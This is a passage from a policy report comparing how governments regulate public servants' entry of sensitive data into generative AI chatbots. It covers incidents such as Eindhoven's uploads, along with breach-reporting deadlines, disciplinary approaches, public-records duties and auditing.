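NCSC Ireland's *Cybersecurity Guidance on Generative AI for PSBs* advises public sector staff against entering information that would help an attacker, such as network layouts, source code and equipment lists. It also advises against using these tools to answer parliamentary questions or queries from the public. This second restriction concerns the task, so it applies even if the prompt contains only public information.

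Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relies more on permission. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* lets staff with a business need use approved tools and any online AI tool that opens on a DWP device. They need a governance board's approval before using personal data, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information or unpublished program code with an AI tool. Because the policy relies on the department's network block to define which tools are allowed, staff may use a new chatbot that hasn't been added to the block list. The approval requirement spares employees a difficult judgement, but a board is unlikely to answer in time for a caseworker who needs a summary within hours.

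The NCSC returned to the subject on 7 September 2026 with advice on shadow AI. It cited Microsoft research in which 71% of British employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. Microsoft sells approved tools, so it benefits from such findings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the NCSC wants employers to reduce this use but not expect to eliminate it, because they cannot block every tool. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the agency as "not recommending that individuals stop using AI", although the article's headline calls the advice a crackdown. The NCSC asks employees to consider which service they are using before they share work data, and asks employers to find out why staff want unapproved tools.

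### Canada, the United States, Pakistan and the UAE

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2024) wants federal institutions to consult lawyers and experts in privacy and security before they deploy generative AI for public use. Canada's rule for individual employees is that they should not enter personal or sensitive information into tools the government does not manage.

The United States has no single federal rule on what text government employees may enter into which chatbots. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to write their own policies on generative AI within 270 days, or by 29 December 2025. In a second memorandum, M-25-22, it told agencies to use their contracts to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Those contracts don't cover employees' personal accounts.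 The rules on controlled unclassified information still apply whatever an agency's AI policy permits.

Pakistan's National Cyber Emergency Response Team issued instructions on AI use in a handbook for government employees in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Public servants told not to feed sensitive data into AI* (2026) reports that officials may use only AI tools their department has approved. They may not give public AI tools any classified documents, government emails, source code or personal information about citizens. They must remove names and other sensitive details from prompts and files before submitting them. Anyone who accidentally discloses confidential information must report it immediately to the IT or cybersecurity team.

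These instructions give some protection against a single mistake. If an official overlooks a name in text they enter into an approved tool, for example, the department may have a contract that limits what the supplier can do with that text. But employees who deliberately paste text to save time could easily conclude that the duty to report accidents does not apply to them.

In November 2026, the United Arab Emirates' labour ministry warned employees against entering confidential information or internal documents into public AI tools. Ata (2026) reports in *UAE warns employees against sharing confidential data with AI tools* that the ministry's magazine also highlighted ElevenLabs, a tool with a free version that turns written reports into audio, although using it on an internal report would go against the ministry's warning.

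### Advice for people who build AI systems

Cybersecurity agencies also write for organisations that build or install AI systems. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA, with partners in more than a dozen other countries, published guidelines on designing, developing, deploying and operating AI systems securely. In May 2025 CISA and several partners published advice on protecting the data these systems use, for example by encrypting it and recording where it came from. The NCSC's September advice on shadow AI refers readers to joint guidance on AI agents. All of this could help an agency that runs a gateway for its staff, but a caseworker using a chatbot in a browser could act on very little of it.

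Some of these agencies' other publications cover what staff type into AI tools. In January 2024 the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including CISA and the Canadian and German agencies advised organisations to be careful about what staff give to generative AI, because that information could become training data. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, warns that everything users enter into an externally run model goes to its operator. The French agency, ANSSI, goes further in its April 2024 guide, which is mainly for people building AI systems but also recommends that organisations forbid the use of online AI tools for work involving sensitive data. NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* with Australia gives small firms, which may include government contractors, a checklist and lists data leaks among the main risks.

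David C and Paul J gave separate advice for public chatbots and private models. They told people to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots. They suggested that an organisation wanting to use such information with a private model ask whether the supplier's researchers or partners can see the data, and when the supplier's employees may read a query. They also expected self-hosting to be very expensive, which is less true now that anyone can download capable models.

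### The caseworker's file in three countries

The table assumes that the caseworker with the forty-page file works for a national government body in Australia, Britain or Pakistan, although Australian states and British councils do most child protection work and have their own rules. For Australia, it uses the federal rules for public tools and the Department of Finance's rules for its approved tool. It uses the DWP's policy for Britain and the new handbook for Pakistan.

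| What the caseworker wants to do | Australia | Britain | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste the whole file into a personal ChatGPT account | No | Only with a board's approval | No |
| Remove the names, then paste it into the same account | No, if the family is still identifiable or the text is still sensitive | Only with a board's approval, if the family is still identifiable or the text is still sensitive | No, unless the department has approved ChatGPT |
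| Put the whole file into an approved service | Yes, after privacy checks | Only with a board's approval | Only after removing names and other sensitive details |
| Translate a public leaflet with ChatGPT | Yes, if the agency agrees | Yes, if the site opens on a work device | No, unless the department has approved ChatGPT |

None of the three lets the caseworker paste the whole file into ChatGPT without asking anyone. They differ on the leaflet, which contains no secrets, because Pakistan's rule depends on which tool is used, while Australia's depends mainly on what the text says. A strict rule about tools is easier to follow, but it forbids some harmless work.

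The effort needed to use an approved service differs between governments. At the Department of Finance, according to IDM, employees who want to use personal information with the full version of Copilot must first complete a privacy assessment and consult the privacy team. They must also confirm that the people concerned have received a notice that the department may use AI with their information. In Pakistan, the caseworker would have to remove every name, ask for the summary and then put the names back, which could use up much of the time saved.

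### Preserving the evidence

The chat may be the only exact record of what left the agency. An agency that learns of an upload may want the employee to delete the chat at once, but that could erase the record. The New South Wales authority had to ask its former temporary worker several times before it got the right spreadsheet.

Saving the conversation before deleting it is safer. The employee can export it, or open it while a colleague copies it to the agency's own system. The agency also needs to record which product and account the employee used, when they sent the text and whether training was switched on. It should also note whether they clicked the thumbs-up button, saved the file in the account's library or created a shared link. This can take less than an hour if the employee cooperates. The employee can then delete the chat, any saved file and any link.

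The agency can then assess the harm from what the employee sent. Two people should probably read a sensitive file, one who knows the case and one who knows privacy law. A caseworker might see that a street name reveals a family's new address, while a privacy officer may not know that the family is in hiding.

### Eindhoven's request to OpenAI

After finding the uploads in October 2025, Eindhoven asked OpenAI to delete the files, blocked public AI websites and allowed staff to use only Copilot inside the city's secured environment. Lintermans reports the request but mentions no reply from OpenAI, and no public account confirms that OpenAI deleted anything.

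OpenAI would have needed a way to find the files. If employees had used personal accounts, the city might have been able to supply times, file names and its own internet address, but not necessarily the account names. The employees could have deleted the chats themselves if the city knew who they were and they still had their accounts. The American court order that required OpenAI to keep deleted chats stopped applying to new chats in late September, so it would not have prevented most of these files from being deleted.

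The city had found uploads to several public AI sites, including ChatGPT. A deletion request to OpenAI could not remove files from the other sites. It also could not reliably remove a copy that OpenAI had already separated from the user's account for training, or a file's influence on a trained model.

Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, residents of some countries can themselves ask the company to stop certain personal information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. This is useful if the model has started to repeat something about the mother, but it does not directly address a file in an employee's chat history. She would also have to know about the upload before she could complain.

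### Who has to be told, and when

Under the GDPR, an agency must report a personal data breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. If the breach is likely to create a high risk, the agency must also tell the people affected. British law has the same thresholds and deadline.

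The deadline runs from when the agency becomes aware of the upload, and weekends count. If the caseworker pastes the file on a Friday afternoon and tells the privacy officer at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agency would normally have until 9 a.m. on Thursday. An upload of one colleague's office telephone number might fall below the threshold for reporting, but a child protection file would almost certainly meet it, and would probably also meet the higher threshold for telling the family.

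The first report to the regulator can be incomplete. After hackers stole data from the Dutch council Gemeente Epe, the council sent a provisional report within 72 hours and completed it days later (Gemeente Epe, 2026). Its investigation found that the stolen data included copies of 1,022 identity documents, 845 of them still valid. An agency that has only part of a caseworker's chat can likewise report what it knows and add the rest later.

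The Australian rules leave more time and vary by jurisdiction:

| Jurisdiction | When the agency must report | Time limit | Telling the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Britain | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Required if the risk is high |
| Australian federal agencies | If serious harm is likely | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable | Required if serious harm is likely |
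| New South Wales | If serious harm is likely | Up to 30 days to assess, with extensions possible, then immediately | Required if serious harm is likely |
| Victoria | If a security incident has at least a limited impact | 30 days after identifying it | No general legal duty |

The New South Wales minister learned of the flood victims' spreadsheet on 7 July 2025. Even if the authority first suspected a breach that day, the ordinary 30-day assessment period would have ended on 6 August, two months before it notified the public. The authority may have extended that period while it waited for the right file. A European agency in the same position would have had to send the regulator an early report, though it could have taken longer to write to each applicant.

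American federal agencies have more discretion over whom to tell. Under a 2017 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, they weigh how sensitive the data is, how likely someone is to use it and what kind of breach occurred. They must also report a major incident to Congress within seven days.

Eindhoven did not write to residents individually. According to Lintermans, the city said it could not determine how much staff had uploaded before the 30 days it checked. That reason is convincing for the earlier files but less so for the files the city had counted, some of which it had identified as youth-care records and CVs. The GDPR allows a public announcement instead of individual letters if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

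Once an agency knows about an upload, it must also mention it when the residents affected ask who has received their data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that people who ask this are normally entitled to the recipients' actual names. If the mother in the caseworker's file asks, the agency must now name OpenAI as a recipient.

Pinsent Masons warns that the Dutch regulator can fine organisations that fail to report breaches, and suggests adding chatbot examples to breach policies and training. A caseworker who has only seen examples about lost laptops may not realise that asking a chatbot for a summary can be a breach.

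### Discipline and honest reporting

An agency has the best chance of limiting the damage if the employee reports the upload the same day. Employees will be less willing to report it if they are likely to be dismissed. Samsung threatened to dismiss staff who broke its 2023 ban, and the Swedish social insurance staff who used Google Translate now face a prosecutor's review. Colleagues who hear of such cases may delete their own chats instead of reporting them.

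It is plausible that punishment discourages employees from reporting chatbot uploads, but no study appears to have tested this. In its September advice, the NCSC asks employers to create a culture in which employees can discuss security problems openly, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

American aviation has dealt with the same problem for decades by letting pilots report unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not fine them or suspend their licence, unless the violation was deliberate or a crime. An agency could make a similar promise to employees who report a first upload within a day and help to recover the text. It could reserve dismissal for people who hide an upload, repeat it or take data for their own gain.

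The promise would have to cover employees who pasted text deliberately but without bad intentions, or it would leave out most of the people the agency wants to hear from. But some employees may take less care if they expect forgiveness, and the family in the file may reasonably want someone to face consequences. The agency can still hold responsible any managers who gave staff no usable tool or no clear rule.

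### Chats as public records

An official's chat about government business may be a public record, even in a personal account. *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* (Hartholt, 2026) told Dutch officials in October that chats they use to prepare policy may have to be disclosed under the Woo, the country's open government law. Deleting the chats can also have legal consequences. Existing laws largely cover these chats, but government bodies still lack practical guidelines.

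In March 2025 *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to get the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. Neither question was secret, but an official's question about an unannounced prison closure would have left a record too.

Records law can therefore require an agency to keep a chat that privacy law gives it reason to delete. The agency can usually satisfy both by saving a copy in its own records system and then deleting the version in the consumer account. It can remove the family's details before releasing anything to a journalist. But if the caseworker has already deleted the only copy, the agency may be unable to answer a records request or show a court how a report was written.

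Australia's Department of Finance has written some of the practical rules that Dutch officials lack. IDM reports that staff must disclose their use of AI when it significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, or when no subject expert has checked the result. They need not disclose routine drafting they have reviewed themselves. The department refers staff to the National Archives of Australia for guidance on record-keeping.

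Entering legal advice into a chatbot could also put legal privilege at risk, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. On 12 June 2026 a judge in Rotterdam considered whether privilege covered a message to a lawyer that a criminal suspect had drafted with ChatGPT. The judge noted that an external AI system stores both the user's input and its own output. The law firm CMS published a warning titled *One prompt can cost you privilege*. The case involved a private individual, but a government lawyer who pastes confidential advice into a consumer account could face the same argument.

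### Has anyone checked whether staff follow the rules?

No audit office seems to have published a systematic check of employees' prompts against any of these rules, and the closest official studies examine something else. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that agencies had published only 5% of their AI systems in the national algorithm register. That figure covers systems that agencies run, such as the 23 used by the police, and reveals little about what officials type into ChatGPT.

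Eindhoven shows how much an ordinary privacy review can miss. PONT Data&Privacy's *Geïntensiveerde toezicht bij de gemeente Eindhoven beëindigd* reports that the Dutch regulator wrote to the city on 13 October to say it was ending its close supervision because Eindhoven had met all the conditions. The article gives the year as 2026, but it was already online in December 2025, so the letter must date from 2025. The regulator ended its supervision in the middle of the month in which staff uploaded 2,368 files to public AI sites, ten days before the city reported the uploads.

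The conditions included adopting a privacy policy, and Eindhoven may well have met them. But the city found out what employees were doing in their browsers by checking its internet traffic, not through its policies or officers.

Agencies' own figures reveal little if the agencies have not looked for breaches. In a freedom of information request, someone asked British public bodies how often putting personal information into a chatbot had caused a breach since January 2022. The National Archives in London replied that it had no record of any such breach and did not use chatbot tools. That may be right, but an archivist could have used a personal account without the institution recording it.

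European auditors can start from a better source, because the GDPR requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those too minor to report. An auditor could compare that list with a month of browser or DLP records to see how many uploads are missing. If an agency had 200 confirmed uploads of personal data but only three entries, employees were either failing to recognise breaches or choosing not to report them. The auditor could interview a sample of those employees, with a promise of no punishment, to help determine which.
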